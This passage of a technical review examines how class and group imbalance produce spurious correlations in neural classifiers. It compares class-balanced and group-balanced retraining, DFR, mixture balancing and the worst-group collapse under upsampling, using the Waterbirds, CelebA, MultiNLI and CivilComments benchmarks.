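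The theorem applies only when the spurious attribute is much larger in the input than the core feature. Puli and colleagues chose $B=10$ to imitate the finding that networks usually learn spurious attributes first. The theorem doesn't give the corresponding value for the background of a photograph.

### Why throwing away data can help

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, also study max-margin linear classifiers, and they analyse class imbalance and group imbalance side by side. A max-margin boundary lies midway between the closest points of the two classes, so it depends on extreme examples. Larger samples contain more extreme examples if the distribution has tails. The largest of 56 draws from a standard normal distribution is typically about 2.2, and the largest of 3,498 is about 3.5. (Those are the numbers of waterbirds and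 landbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set.)

When classes are imbalanced, examples of the frequent class extend further towards the middle and push the boundary towards the rare class. Under the paper's conditions, the boundary's direction stays about right and most of the error is in the constant $b$. Discarding examples of the frequent class restores the symmetry between the classes.

For imbalanced groups, they give the two classes equal sizes. Each of the two majority groups, where class and attribute match, has $p$ examples, and each of the two minority groups has a much smaller number $m$. With classes and attributes coded as ±1, the centre of a group is at $y\mu+a\psi$, where $\mu$ is the effect of the class and $\psi$, at right angles to it, is the effect of the attribute. All groups have the same spherically symmetric distribution around their centres. Write $X(n)$ for the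 typical largest value among $n$ draws in a given direction. If

$$X(p)-X(m)\ge 2\lVert\psi\rVert$$

plus small terms for sampling error, then as $p$ grows the max-margin classifier approaches the one that would be ideal if the minority groups did not exist. Its direction tilts towards the attribute, with weights on the core and spurious features in the ratio $\lVert\mu\rVert:\lVert\psi\rVert$. Cutting every group to $m$ examples lowers the worst-group error. Both results hold with high probability. If $X(p)-X(m)$ instead becomes negligible compared with $\lVert\psi\rVert$, as for uniform distributions, which have no tails, the tilt disappears and there is nothing to gain from discarding data.

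Class imbalance therefore shifts the decision boundary, while group imbalance rotates it. Class subsetting would not remove any examples in the group-imbalanced case, because the classes are already equal in size. Upweighting would not help a max-margin classifier in either case, because the same extreme points determine the boundary whatever their weights. The 2020 analysis of overparameterisation draws the same distinction between reweighting examples and removing them.

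However, the theorem explains only limited reliance on the spurious feature, because it requires the attribute's effect to be small compared with the difference in tails. In the paper's Gaussian example, with 1,000 minority examples and 1,000,000 majority examples, the spurious feature's weight can be at most about 12% of the core feature's. Reliance on a strong attribute, such as an entire background, may need a different explanation. The theorem also assumes that the classes move further apart as the sample grows, so that they remain separable.

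Chaudhuri and colleagues checked whether their low-dimensional theory was relevant to real networks by reducing the 2,048 features to the four combinations that explained about 99% of their variance. On CelebA, a linear classifier trained on these four had a worst-group accuracy of 40%, compared with 83% when the data was group-balanced. On Waterbirds the figures were 66% and 89%. The last layer can therefore fail without thousands of inputs, although the network that produced the features had many more. Histograms of the leading features had visible tails, which fits the theory but doesn't establish that tails caused the failure.

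### Simple features come first

All of these accounts describe where training ends up. Another explanation concerns the order in which a network learns. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a very simple version, with an input of only two numbers, $\beta_c y$ and $\beta_s a$. The constants $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ are the strengths of the core and spurious features, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which attribute and class match. Starting from zero, the weight on the core feature grows in proportion to $\beta_c$, and the weight on the spurious one in proportion to $\beta_s(2\alpha-1)$. The spurious feature leads if

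$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c.$$

This happens once the spurious feature is 1.11 times as strong as the core feature at a 95% match, as in Waterbirds, or twice as strong at a 75% match. Experiments with a linear model on synthetic data showed a transition at this boundary.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a related result for a small neural network with one hidden layer. Every coordinate of an input is +1 or −1, and the class depends on whether the first two coordinates differ. Neither is informative alone, so the network has to learn the combination. A third coordinate matches the class in all but a share $\lambda$ of the examples and is much simpler to use. The classes are equally frequent and the labels contain no errors. Each training step uses new examples, so memorising old ones does not help.

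At first, both features grow exponentially, but the spurious one has a large head start. Once it dominates, the network classifies the majority examples correctly and with growing confidence. Confident correct predictions produce almost no updates, so the core feature gets too little signal to grow. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even with roughly enough data to learn the core feature if the spurious one were absent.

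The proof requires $\lambda$ to shrink towards zero as the number of coordinates grows. For a fixed $\lambda$ they offer simulations and a simplified model of a single neuron. In the simplified model, before the core feature has been learned, the margin that comes from the spurious feature settles at

$$\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.05$ this is 2.94, which is also the size of the offsets in class-balanced Waterbirds, because both numbers are the log-odds of the class given only the attribute. The core feature then grows at the rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$ and eventually overtakes the spurious one. The rate is 0.40 if the minority makes up 10% of the data and 0.09 if it makes up 1%, so the core feature takes much longer to overtake when the minority is small.

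In the simulations with larger $\lambda$, the network learned the core feature but kept the spurious one in separate neurons, so retraining the last layer can help. In the extreme case of the theorem, the network hardly learns the core feature, so even group-balanced retraining would have little of it to use.

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of long training. It proposes that once the spurious feature is saturated, the majority examples contribute so little to the updates that the minority examples can dominate them, and that in capable models this is enough to overcome the preference for simple features. The fixed-$\lambda$ simulations of LaBonte and Muthukumar are consistent with this. A network can therefore escape its reliance on a spurious attribute, but whether it does depends on the minority's share and the length of training, and class balancing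 isn't designed to correct either.

Class imbalance may also make a spurious correlation worse. Hackstein and Bender (2025) argue in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* that a rare class often has too few examples to show what defines it, so a classifier is more likely to learn any pattern that happens to separate those few examples from the rest. If they are right, a classifier can learn a spurious attribute because a class was rare, and balancing the classes afterwards would correct the threshold without removing the attribute from the features.

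## What happened when class-balanced retraining was tried on spurious correlations?

If the derivation is right, class-balanced retraining should raise worst-group accuracy where the classes differ in size, but fall short of group balancing where class and attribute are correlated in the retraining data. Experiments on the four benchmarks mostly agree. Waterbirds is an apparent exception. Class balancing works as well as group balancing there because of how the held-out images were chosen.

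### Balancing the training of the whole network

Idrissi and colleagues applied balancing to whole networks, not just to the last layer. They compared ERM with upsampling and subsetting, each applied to classes and to groups, and with two specialised methods. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), from Sagawa and colleagues, uses group labels to keep shifting weight towards the groups with the highest loss. Just train twice (JTT) trains one network briefly, then trains a second on data in which the examples the first one got wrong appear many times.

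Every method got the same tuning budget as ERM, with five runs of each combination of settings. The table shows worst-group accuracy as a percentage.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | no | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| JTT | no | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Class upsampling | no | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
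| Class subsetting | no | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Group upsampling | yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsetting | yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Class upsampling did slightly better than JTT on average. Group subsetting came within two points of group DRO and took about an eighth of the time per pass through the data. Idrissi and colleagues concluded that simple balancing performs about as well as the specialised methods, and questioned whether the benchmarks are hard enough to show the value of more complicated methods.

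Class upsampling helped most on the datasets where the class counts suggest it should. Compared with ERM, it added 6.2 points on CivilComments and 3.2 on CelebA, but only 0.6 on Waterbirds and 0.4 on MultiNLI. But these differences are small relative to the variation between runs. Among the four methods that trained without group labels, the only clear difference was that class subsetting did worse on CivilComments.

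All seven methods used attribute labels to choose the final model, which narrowed the gaps between them. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. They concluded that attribute labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

Group DRO's lead on MultiNLI is the one large exception to their main conclusion. They attribute this to how few sentence pairs contain a negation word, which means balancing gives up a lot to remove a correlation that affects little of the data. Group subsetting, for example, keeps only 9,126 of the 206,175 training pairs, or 4.4%.

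### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues moved the balancing to the last layer. They hypothesized that ERM learns the core features but gives them too little weight, as the experiment with grey backgrounds suggested. Another test on Waterbirds supports this. They gave a network each bird without its background, each background without its bird, and the complete picture. The score for the complete picture was close to the sum of the other two, which roughly matches the derivation's treatment of the core and attribute terms as separate quantities that add up.

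Once ERM has trained the whole network, DFR proceeds as follows.

1. Pass the held-out examples through the frozen network and record their features. Rescale each feature to have mean zero and standard deviation one.
2. Keep every held-out example of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each other group.
3. Fit a logistic regression to these features, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. To set the strength of the penalty, fit on half of the validation data and compare worst-group accuracies on the other half. Then refit on all of it.
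4. Repeat the fit with ten different random samples and average the weights.

This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI, and from 55.6% to 70.1% on the version of CivilComments with overlapping groups. Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points compared with ERM. Group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set, reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% on the same datasets, in that order.

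The hypothesis has limits. In one experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that a chosen share of the training images in each class had that class's own colour. A small network trained without this correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%. When the share was 95%, ERM reached 40.8% and DFR 91.6%, so the features were nearly intact. When it was 99.5%, ERM fell to 0% and DFR to 80.4%. The network had therefore learned a good deal about the digits even when it misclassified every image in the worst group, but its features had also lost information that a new last layer couldn't recover.

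Pretraining also matters, at least on Waterbirds. When the network started from random weights instead of pretrained ones, worst-group accuracy was 6.9% for ERM and only 53.9% for DFR. On CelebA, which has far more training images, DFR still reached 85.0% without pretraining.

Useful information can also be lost before the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) therefore retrains a classifier on selected features from all layers, and reports significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. So last-layer retraining can give weak results because the last layer lacks useful features or because the held-out set is badly balanced.

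### Class-balanced retraining compared with DFR

LaBonte and colleagues tested whether the held-out set has to be group-balanced. They retrained the last layer on half of the validation data using either no balancing, class upsampling or group upsampling (their version of DFR), and kept everything else the same. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs, and the last two rows are differences between the rows above.

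| Last-layer retraining | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unbalanced | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| Class-balanced | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Group-balanced (DFR) | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |
| Gain from balancing classes | 4.6 | 31.8 | 22.8 | 0.1 |
| Further gain from balancing groups | −0.2 | 13.3 | 1.4 | 6.1 |

Averaged over the four datasets, class-balanced retraining reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76% for unbalanced retraining. LaBonte and colleagues therefore recommend it as a simple but strong baseline for people who have no group labels. But the results varied widely between datasets.

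The results on MultiNLI, CivilComments and CelebA broadly match the predictions from the offsets. On MultiNLI, class balancing changed worst-group accuracy by only 0.1 points. On CivilComments, it improved worst-group accuracy nearly as much as group balancing did. On CelebA, class balancing raised it by 32 points, and group balancing added another 13.

A lower threshold for "blond" is enough to help blond men, so the 32-point gain on CelebA doesn't show that class balancing removed most of the model's reliance on gender.

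Balancing the classes during the first stage made little difference. Class-balanced retraining of a network first trained with unbalanced ERM gave 92.3%, 71.1%, 78.4% and 64.7%, in the order of the table. This is useful for anyone who wants to correct an existing network without repeating the first stage.

### Changing the group proportions while the classes stay equal

In another experiment, LaBonte and colleagues kept the class sizes fixed and changed only the group sizes. On CelebA they started with 92 pictures from each of the four groups, then replaced blond men with blond women, keeping the total at 368. The log odds ratios in this table are calculated from those counts.

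| Blond men | Blond women | Log odds ratio | Worst-group accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 92 | 92 | 0 | 88.7% |
| 46 | 138 | 1.1 | 83.7% |
| 23 | 161 | 1.9 | 78.2% |
| about 12 | about 172 | 2.7 | 72.0% |

With only two or three blond men left, the figure was 61.1%, still well above the 44.1% of ERM without class balancing. So equal class sizes help even when the retraining set contains almost no examples of the worst group, and the remaining 28 points depend on how many of those examples it contains.

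In the last row of the table, the log odds ratio matches that of the full held-out set, and the worst-group accuracy of 72.0% is close to the 71.1% that class-balanced retraining achieved on the full set with the same kind of network. The full set has 9,934 pictures, including about 91 blond men, so on CelebA the proportions seem to matter more than the amount of data. This is only one comparison, and both figures vary by two or three points between runs.

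Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds also depended strongly on group balance. It was 90.4% with balanced groups and 73.6% when LaBonte and colleagues kept a quarter of the minority examples. When they kept a smaller fraction, it fell below ERM's 72.4%, although by then fewer than ten minority examples remained.

Cutting the worst groups to 2.5% of their balanced size barely changed worst-group accuracy on CivilComments (76.1% to 75.3%) or MultiNLI (68.3% to 67.3%). Both drops are within the variation between runs. A correlation in the retraining data therefore doesn't always do visible harm. It can affect the last layer only to the extent that the features represent the spurious attribute and don't fully determine the class.

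### The "free lunch"

LaBonte and colleagues then considered the case where only a training set is available, with no separate held-out data. They compared training a network on the whole set with class-balanced ERM to training it on a random 95% and using the remaining 5% for class-balanced last-layer retraining. Neither method used group labels, even for choosing settings.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
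|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Class-balanced ERM on all the data | 72.6 | 66.3 | 60.2 | 67.4 |
| ERM on 95%, last layer on 5% | 72.4 | 74.1 | 80.7 | 64.4 |

They called this a "free lunch" because splitting the data improved results on CelebA by 8 points and on CivilComments by 20 without additional data or labels. When they added the validation images to the pool before splitting it, results on Waterbirds also improved slightly. They suggested that results on MultiNLI got worse because the first stage needed all the available data.

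Class-balanced retraining helped when it used a random 5% of the training data that had been held out from the network. This was surprising because that 5% has the same group imbalance as the rest. Retraining on the original training examples did not produce the gain, reaching 66.9% on CelebA and 61.9% on CivilComments, so examples new to the network seemed to be more useful. LaBonte and colleagues left the explanation to later work.

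### A revised explanation

In December 2025, Hill and colleagues, including two of the researchers behind the "free lunch" paper, published an attempt to explain it. They started from a hypothesis about neural collapse, in which continued training pulls the features of each training example towards the average for its class. Majority groups would dominate that average and so bias the original last layer. Held-out examples would not have collapsed, and retraining on them might lead to a max-margin classifier that relies less on the attribute.

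To measure collapse, they compared the spread of features within classes with the spread between class averages:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{K}\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\big).$$

$K$ is the number of classes, the two $\Sigma$ are covariance matrices and $\dagger$ denotes a pseudo-inverse. Full collapse would bring the value to zero, but it did not approach zero on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The training and held-out values stayed within a factor of ten of each other.

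The max-margin part of the hypothesis failed as well. If margins explained robustness, groups with a larger minimum margin on the held-out set should have had higher test accuracy, but the correlation was at most 0.53 for any group and close to zero on CivilComments. The retrained layer also approached the max-margin solution very slowly and was still some way from it after ten times the usual number of steps. This limits how much the max-margin theorems of Puli and colleagues and of Chaudhuri and colleagues can explain about last-layer retraining, which normally stops long before it reaches that solution.

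Hill and colleagues then tested whether the group balance of the held-out set was responsible. They defined the group ratio as the size of the minority groups divided by the size of the majority groups, and set it to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, separately for each stage. They kept the total amount of data in each stage constant and the classes equal in size. To make the comparison fair, they trained the ERM baseline on the held-out data as well.

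Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set had a higher group ratio than the training set, and it did harm when the ratio was lower. A last layer retrained at a given ratio had about the same worst-group accuracy as a whole network trained at that ratio. Worst-group accuracy after retraining also correlated with that of ERM across the group ratios, with an average correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, about 0.74 on CelebA and about 0.80 on MultiNLI. The direct comparison of group ratios is better evidence, because these coefficients rest on few points and ranged from 0.35 to 0.93 on CelebA.

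Whether this experiment tested a spurious correlation in a given dataset depends on which groups count as minorities. Hill and colleagues use the formal definition, under which a minority group is any group except the largest in its class. Men are therefore the minority in both CelebA classes, and pairs with a negation word are the minority in all three MultiNLI classes. Giving every class the same group ratio then makes class and attribute independent, so the log odds ratio is zero at every setting, and the experiment varies attribute imbalance instead. In Waterbirds and CivilComments, the minority groups of the two classes have opposite attribute values, so a group ratio of $r$ gives a log odds ratio of $2\log(1/r)$, or about 6 when $r=0.05$. If the construction followed the stated definition, the experiment tested a spurious correlation only in these two datasets, which are also the two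 with correlations above 0.9.

Next, Hill and colleagues went back to the benchmarks' usual group proportions and took the Waterbirds held-out set from the training data. Retraining the last layer without class balancing was either worse than ERM or within one standard deviation of it on all four datasets, so new examples alone do not help.

They also tried every combination of no balancing, upsampling, subsetting and upweighting in the two stages. Class-balanced retraining generally matched the best class-balanced ERM, even when it started from a much worse network. This explains most of the "free lunch". LaBonte and colleagues had used upsampling for their ERM baseline, and on CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy can collapse while a whole network trains on upsampled data. Retraining only the last layer avoids that collapse, so it recovers the accuracy that class balancing should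 have achieved.

Three of the combinations, one on CelebA and two on CivilComments, beat every version of ERM by at least one standard deviation. With dozens of combinations and three runs of each, chance could produce a few such results, so they are weak evidence of any additional benefit.

Hill and colleagues describe the success of class-balanced retraining as implicit group balancing. They measure balance by how close the groups are to equal shares of the data, so their description is consistent with the algebra. Class subsetting raises the share of blond men in CelebA from 0.9% to about 2.9%, closer to the 25% they would have under group balancing. The entire increase comes from correcting the class sizes. Other methods go further by giving more weight to examples the first network got wrong, or by balancing inferred groups, as *Let Samples Speak* (2025) does.

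### Why Waterbirds looks like an exception

Class-balanced retraining did as well as DFR on Waterbirds, even though the Waterbirds training set has the strongest correlation between class and attribute of the four datasets. This happened because LaBonte and colleagues followed common practice and retrained on validation images, whose backgrounds are already balanced within each class. Balancing the classes therefore gives all four groups an equal share, as DFR does. Even unbalanced retraining reached 88.0%, because the background gave no information about the class in those images.

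When the held-out images came from the training set instead, the advantage disappeared. In the "free lunch" experiment, class-balanced retraining on 5% of the training images scored 72.4%, no better than ERM. The best of the four splits that LaBonte and colleagues tried reached 77.4%, still about 15 points below DFR. A lack of data may explain part of this shortfall, since 5% of the training set contains only about three waterbirds on land.

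### The shortfall and the log odds ratio

If the correlation in the held-out data causes the shortfall, the gap between class-balanced retraining and DFR should be larger on datasets with a larger log odds ratio. The ratios below are calculated from LaBonte and colleagues' published validation counts and are not results from their paper.

| Dataset | Log odds ratio in the held-out data | Shortfall from DFR (points) |
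|---|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 0.00 | −0.2 |
| CivilComments | 0.85 | 1.4 |
| MultiNLI (entailment against contradiction) | 2.19 | 6.1 |
| CelebA | 2.73 | 13.3 |

The two rankings match, but four datasets are too few to test the relationship. Two unrelated rankings of four items would match by chance one time in 24, and the difference between Waterbirds and CivilComments is within the variation between runs. The datasets also differ in size, in the kind of network used and in how well the features capture the class.

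MultiNLI fits less well than it appears to in the table. When LaBonte and colleagues varied the group proportions in a smaller, class-balanced retraining set, worst-group accuracy stayed between 67% and 68%. Even with almost no minority-group examples, it was higher than the 64.7% from class-balanced retraining on the full held-out set. Something other than group proportions must therefore explain some of the 6.1-point shortfall, perhaps the amount of retraining.

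On CelebA, the shortfall also depends on how the last layer is trained. LaBonte and colleagues adjusted the existing last layer on a small random selection of held-out pictures, with class balancing, instead of fitting a new one to the whole set. This reached 80.2%, compared with 73.7% for full class-balanced retraining, even though a random selection has the same expected group proportions as the whole set. The result varied by more than six points between runs, and they had used group labels to choose the settings. Still, it suggests that ending training close to the original weights can sometimes narrow the gap without changing the correlation.

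## When does class balancing make the worst group worse?

Class balancing can lower worst-group accuracy when a whole network trains on the balanced data. Upsampling and upweighting can do this if training runs too long, and subsetting can do it if the frequent class contains a small minority group. Either failure is easy to mistake for the effect of a spurious correlation.

### Training to completion

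LaBonte and colleagues examined both problems in pretrained networks that they fine-tuned for their 2024 paper, *The Group Robustness is in the Details*. They used ConvNeXt-V2 Base, an image network with 88 million parameters, for Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT Base, a text network with 109 million, for CivilComments. They compared subsetting, upsampling and upweighting with unbalanced ERM, running each method three times. They left out MultiNLI because its classes are already equal in size.

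The training settings were mostly standard. Training continued until the training loss was close to zero (roughly 0.0001 on Waterbirds and 0.001 on the other two datasets), with no early stopping at the best validation accuracy. On CelebA this took about three times as many steps as usual.

With upsampling and upweighting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments rose at first and then collapsed. LaBonte and colleagues state on their conference poster that by the end it was no better than with unbalanced ERM. These two datasets have the most unequal classes, at 5.7 to 1 and 7.8 to 1, compared with 3.3 to 1 for Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA also collapsed with two other kinds of image network, ResNet and Swin Transformer.

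The 2023 "free lunch" paper, in which LaBonte and colleagues first noticed the decline, gives an idea of its size. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. The results in the last row are from earlier papers, so comparisons with them are only approximate.

| Training of the whole network | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unbalanced | 72.4 | 44.1 | 63.8 |
| Class upsampling, no early stopping | 72.6 | 66.3 | 60.2 |
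| Class upsampling, early stopping | 74.5 | 76.8 | 78.9 |

On CivilComments, upsampling without early stopping lost all the benefit of balancing, and early stopping raised accuracy by almost 19 points. On CelebA, upsampling still helped a lot at this length of training. The longer training used in 2024 lowered accuracy further. The early-stopped CelebA result varied by nearly eight points between runs, so the ten-point difference there is uncertain.

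### Why longer training can undo the balancing

LaBonte and colleagues believe the network overfits the minority group within the rare class. On CelebA, upsampling draws each blond picture about 3.4 times per pass through the data and each non-blond picture about 0.6 times, or about 67 and 12 times over the 20 passes they used. The network can memorise the 1,387 blond men one by one, which doesn't help it recognise new ones.

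They did not test this explanation directly, and repetition alone can't account for the difference, because upsampling repeats blond women as often as blond men. There are 16 times as many blond women, so what the network learns from them presumably applies better to new pictures. CivilComments is harder to explain this way, because even the smaller group of toxic comments has 12,731 examples. In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues also found that ERM did worst on toxic comments that mention an identity, the larger of the two toxic groups.

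The max-margin theory suggests that example weights matter little once a network fits all its training data. A long training run may therefore end near the same classifier with or without upsampling, whereas the effect of subsetting can last. This would also explain why accuracy falls back to roughly the level of unbalanced training, though real networks may stop well short of the max-margin solution.

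Idrissi and colleagues had already seen the same decline in an artificial example. They fitted a logistic regression to one core feature, one spurious feature and 1,200 noise features. The core feature alone separated the classes almost perfectly. Group upsampling produced a good classifier, but its worst-group accuracy fell as training continued, so they had to choose the stopping point carefully. They recommend trying subsetting first, partly because it stayed stable over long training.

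### Knowing when to stop

Early stopping appears to prevent the collapse, but it requires a measurement that shows when the collapse begins. Average accuracy is a poor choice because groups such as the blond men in CelebA are too small to affect it much. Hill and colleagues found that average test accuracy differed little between upsampling, upweighting and unbalanced training, even though worst-group accuracy differed widely.

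The problem largely disappears when the validation data has group labels. Idrissi and colleagues trained for up to 60 passes over CelebA and kept the network from the best pass, and class upsampling did slightly better than class subsetting. LaBonte and colleagues didn't use early stopping and found that subsetting did better on the same dataset. So the better method depends partly on whether group labels are available for choosing when to stop training.

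The decline also affects methods that use an early version of the network to find minority examples. JTT assumes that an early network makes most of its mistakes on minority groups and that worst-group accuracy improves later. LaBonte and colleagues observed that worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fell during training, so the early network's mistakes may poorly predict the final network's mistakes.

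### When subsetting removes the wrong examples

Class subsetting did harm on Waterbirds, though it did not cause this collapse. The table, calculated from the training counts, shows how subsetting changes the size of the smaller group in each class. The numbers for the frequent classes are expected values.

| Dataset | Smaller group of the class | Examples before | Examples after | Share of data before | Share after |
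|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | landbirds on water (frequent class) | 184 | 56 | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| | waterbirds on land (rare class) | 56 | 56 | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| CelebA | non-blond men (frequent class) | 66,874 | 11,717 | 41.1% | 24.1% |
| | blond men (rare class) | 1,387 | 1,387 | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| CivilComments | non-toxic, identity mentioned (frequent class) | 90,337 | 11,557 | 33.6% | 18.9% |
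| | toxic, no identity mentioned (rare class) | 12,731 | 12,731 | 4.7% | 20.9% |

On CelebA, subsetting keeps every blond man and more than triples their share of the data. The groups that lose pictures are large enough to still have plenty left. On Waterbirds, the larger class, landbirds, includes a small minority group, and subsetting removes 128 of the 184 landbirds on water. LaBonte and colleagues therefore advise caution with class subsetting when the majority class contains a small minority group. Following this advice requires at least a rough idea of the group sizes.

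They attribute the harm to the group's smaller share of the data, but losing distinct images probably matters more. Upsampling also gives landbirds on water 2.5% of the draws on average, but unlike subsetting, it still uses all 184 of the group's images, and it did much better on Waterbirds.

The number of images doesn't determine worst-group accuracy on its own either. Group subsetting also leaves only 56 landbirds on water, yet Idrissi and colleagues found that it reached 89.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 82.4% for class subsetting. Group subsetting cuts the landbirds on land to 56 as well, so the background no longer predicts the class. Having few examples of a group seems to do most harm when the network still learns to use the spurious attribute from the rest of the data.

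CivilComments is an exception to the rule. Idrissi and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 51.2% with class subsetting, ten points below ERM, even though every group in the table keeps more than 11,000 comments. Subsetting discards 77% of the dataset, so the cause may be a general lack of data.

### Mixture balancing

LaBonte and colleagues proposed a compromise between subsetting and upsampling, which they call mixture balancing.

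1. Remove random examples from the frequent class until the class ratio falls to a chosen value, such as 3 to 1.
2. Train on the remaining data with upsampling, so that each class makes up half of the draws.

A ratio of 1 to 1 is the same as subsetting, and the original ratio is the same as upsampling. At 3 to 1 on CivilComments, the method keeps about 91,500 of the 238,523 non-toxic comments and draws each toxic comment three times as often as each non-toxic one, compared with 7.8 times under upsampling. At 2 to 1 on Waterbirds, about 111 landbirds on water remain.

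These were the best ratios for the two datasets, and mixture balancing at these ratios did better than subsetting, upsampling or upweighting. It reached 77.6% on CivilComments and 81.1% on Waterbirds, where upsampling reached 79.9%. With three runs, the 1.2-point difference on Waterbirds is weak evidence. On CelebA, mixture balancing made the collapse much milder, but plain subsetting was still best at 74.1%.

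Removing data was necessary. When LaBonte and colleagues kept all the data and upsampled the rare class less, the results were worse because the classes were still unequal. The success of mixture balancing fits their explanation of the collapse, since the method reduces repetition while keeping the classes equal. However, it also changes the amount of data and which examples the network has to fit.

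The balancing ratio has to be chosen for each dataset, but this doesn't necessarily require group labels. LaBonte and colleagues got the same choices on all three datasets whether they used validation accuracy on the worst class or on the worst group. They tested this for choosing a balancing method and ratio, not for deciding when to stop training.

The averaging step in DFR similarly exposes the classifier to more examples from the large groups without repeating examples from the small ones. Averaging works here because the last layer is linear. Averaging the weights of several whole networks generally doesn't produce a network that works well.

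### Larger networks

LaBonte and colleagues also compared networks of different sizes, fine-tuning six versions of ConvNeXt-V2 (3.4 to 88 million parameters) and five of BERT (4.4 to 109 million). With a suitable balancing method, larger networks generally had better worst-group accuracy. The improvement was up to 12 points among networks that could fit all their training data, and up to 40 points among those that could not.

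Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed about the same or fell as networks grew, with the largest declines on CivilComments. Average accuracy rose with size in every case, so a larger network can look better while doing worse on one group. Even with suitable balancing, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fell slightly once networks were large enough to fit all the training data, while it kept rising on Waterbirds and CelebA, a difference LaBonte and colleagues can't explain.

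These results qualify the 2020 finding that larger models can do worse on minority groups, which came from networks trained without class balancing. They also extend *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, a 2021 study by Pham and colleagues. That study found that using larger pretrained networks did not hurt worst-group performance, but it did not balance the classes. When LaBonte and colleagues repeated its ResNet experiments with balanced classes, increasing network size helped much more on Waterbirds than it had without balancing. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy but did not change the effect of size.

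In December 2025, Hill and colleagues again found strong effects of the balancing method in ResNet-50, Swin-Tiny and BERT Base. None of these networks is larger than the largest ones tested in 2024, and the two research teams share members. The evidence for the collapse therefore comes from networks with at most 109 million parameters, and it is unclear whether much larger pretrained models behave the same way.

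### Why these failures look like a spurious correlation

LaBonte and colleagues describe class balancing as a way to isolate the effect of group imbalance, but it does this only if the balancing has not damaged accuracy in some other way. Suppose that someone upsamples the rare class, trains a network to completion and finds that one group still has low accuracy. The remaining error may come from a spurious correlation, or the balancing itself may have caused it.

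On CivilComments, most of the gap between class upsampling and DFR came from the way the whole network was trained. In experiments by LaBonte and colleagues, class upsampling of the whole network fell about 22 points short of DFR, but class-balanced last-layer retraining, which avoids the collapse, came within 1.4 points. Attributing the full 22-point gap to group imbalance would therefore greatly overstate its effect.

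Hill and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a collapse does not prove a spurious correlation. They trained whole networks with group upsampling and group upweighting, which remove the correlation between class and attribute from the weighted data. Worst-group accuracy still collapsed on CelebA and CivilComments. With upweighting, it also collapsed on MultiNLI and fell slightly on Waterbirds. Group balancing repeats examples even more than class balancing does. On CelebA, group upsampling draws each blond man about 52 times as often as each non-blond woman.

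A collapse doesn't rule out a spurious correlation either. Once a network has memorised the blond men in its training data, it may classify new ones by their gender, as it would have without balancing. High training accuracy and low test accuracy on the worst group don't show whether a spurious correlation is involved, because the unbalanced CelebA network of Sagawa and colleagues had the same pattern.

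Comparing balancing methods is more informative, because subsetting, upsampling and upweighting all give the groups the same expected shares and leave the log odds ratio unchanged. If their worst-group accuracies differ widely, the cause must be the training or the number of distinct examples rather than the group proportions. Plotting worst-group accuracy during training also helps, since a steep fall from an earlier peak suggests overfitting. If accuracy was low from the start, a late collapse can't be the explanation.

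## What do the data counts and the error table reveal?

When examples have group labels, we can diagnose a failure without any new training. The counts in the training set show which imbalances a network could have learned, and its accuracy on each group suggests which of them caused errors. We can then move the decision threshold to see which errors a single shift corrects.

### Entropy and mutual information

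Yang and colleagues measure class imbalance by normalised entropy,

$$\frac{H(Y)}{\log K},\qquad H(Y)=-\sum_y P(y)\log P(y),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. The value is 1 when all classes are equally frequent and approaches 0 as one class takes over the data. The same formula, applied to the attribute, measures attribute imbalance.

For spurious correlation they use normalised mutual information,

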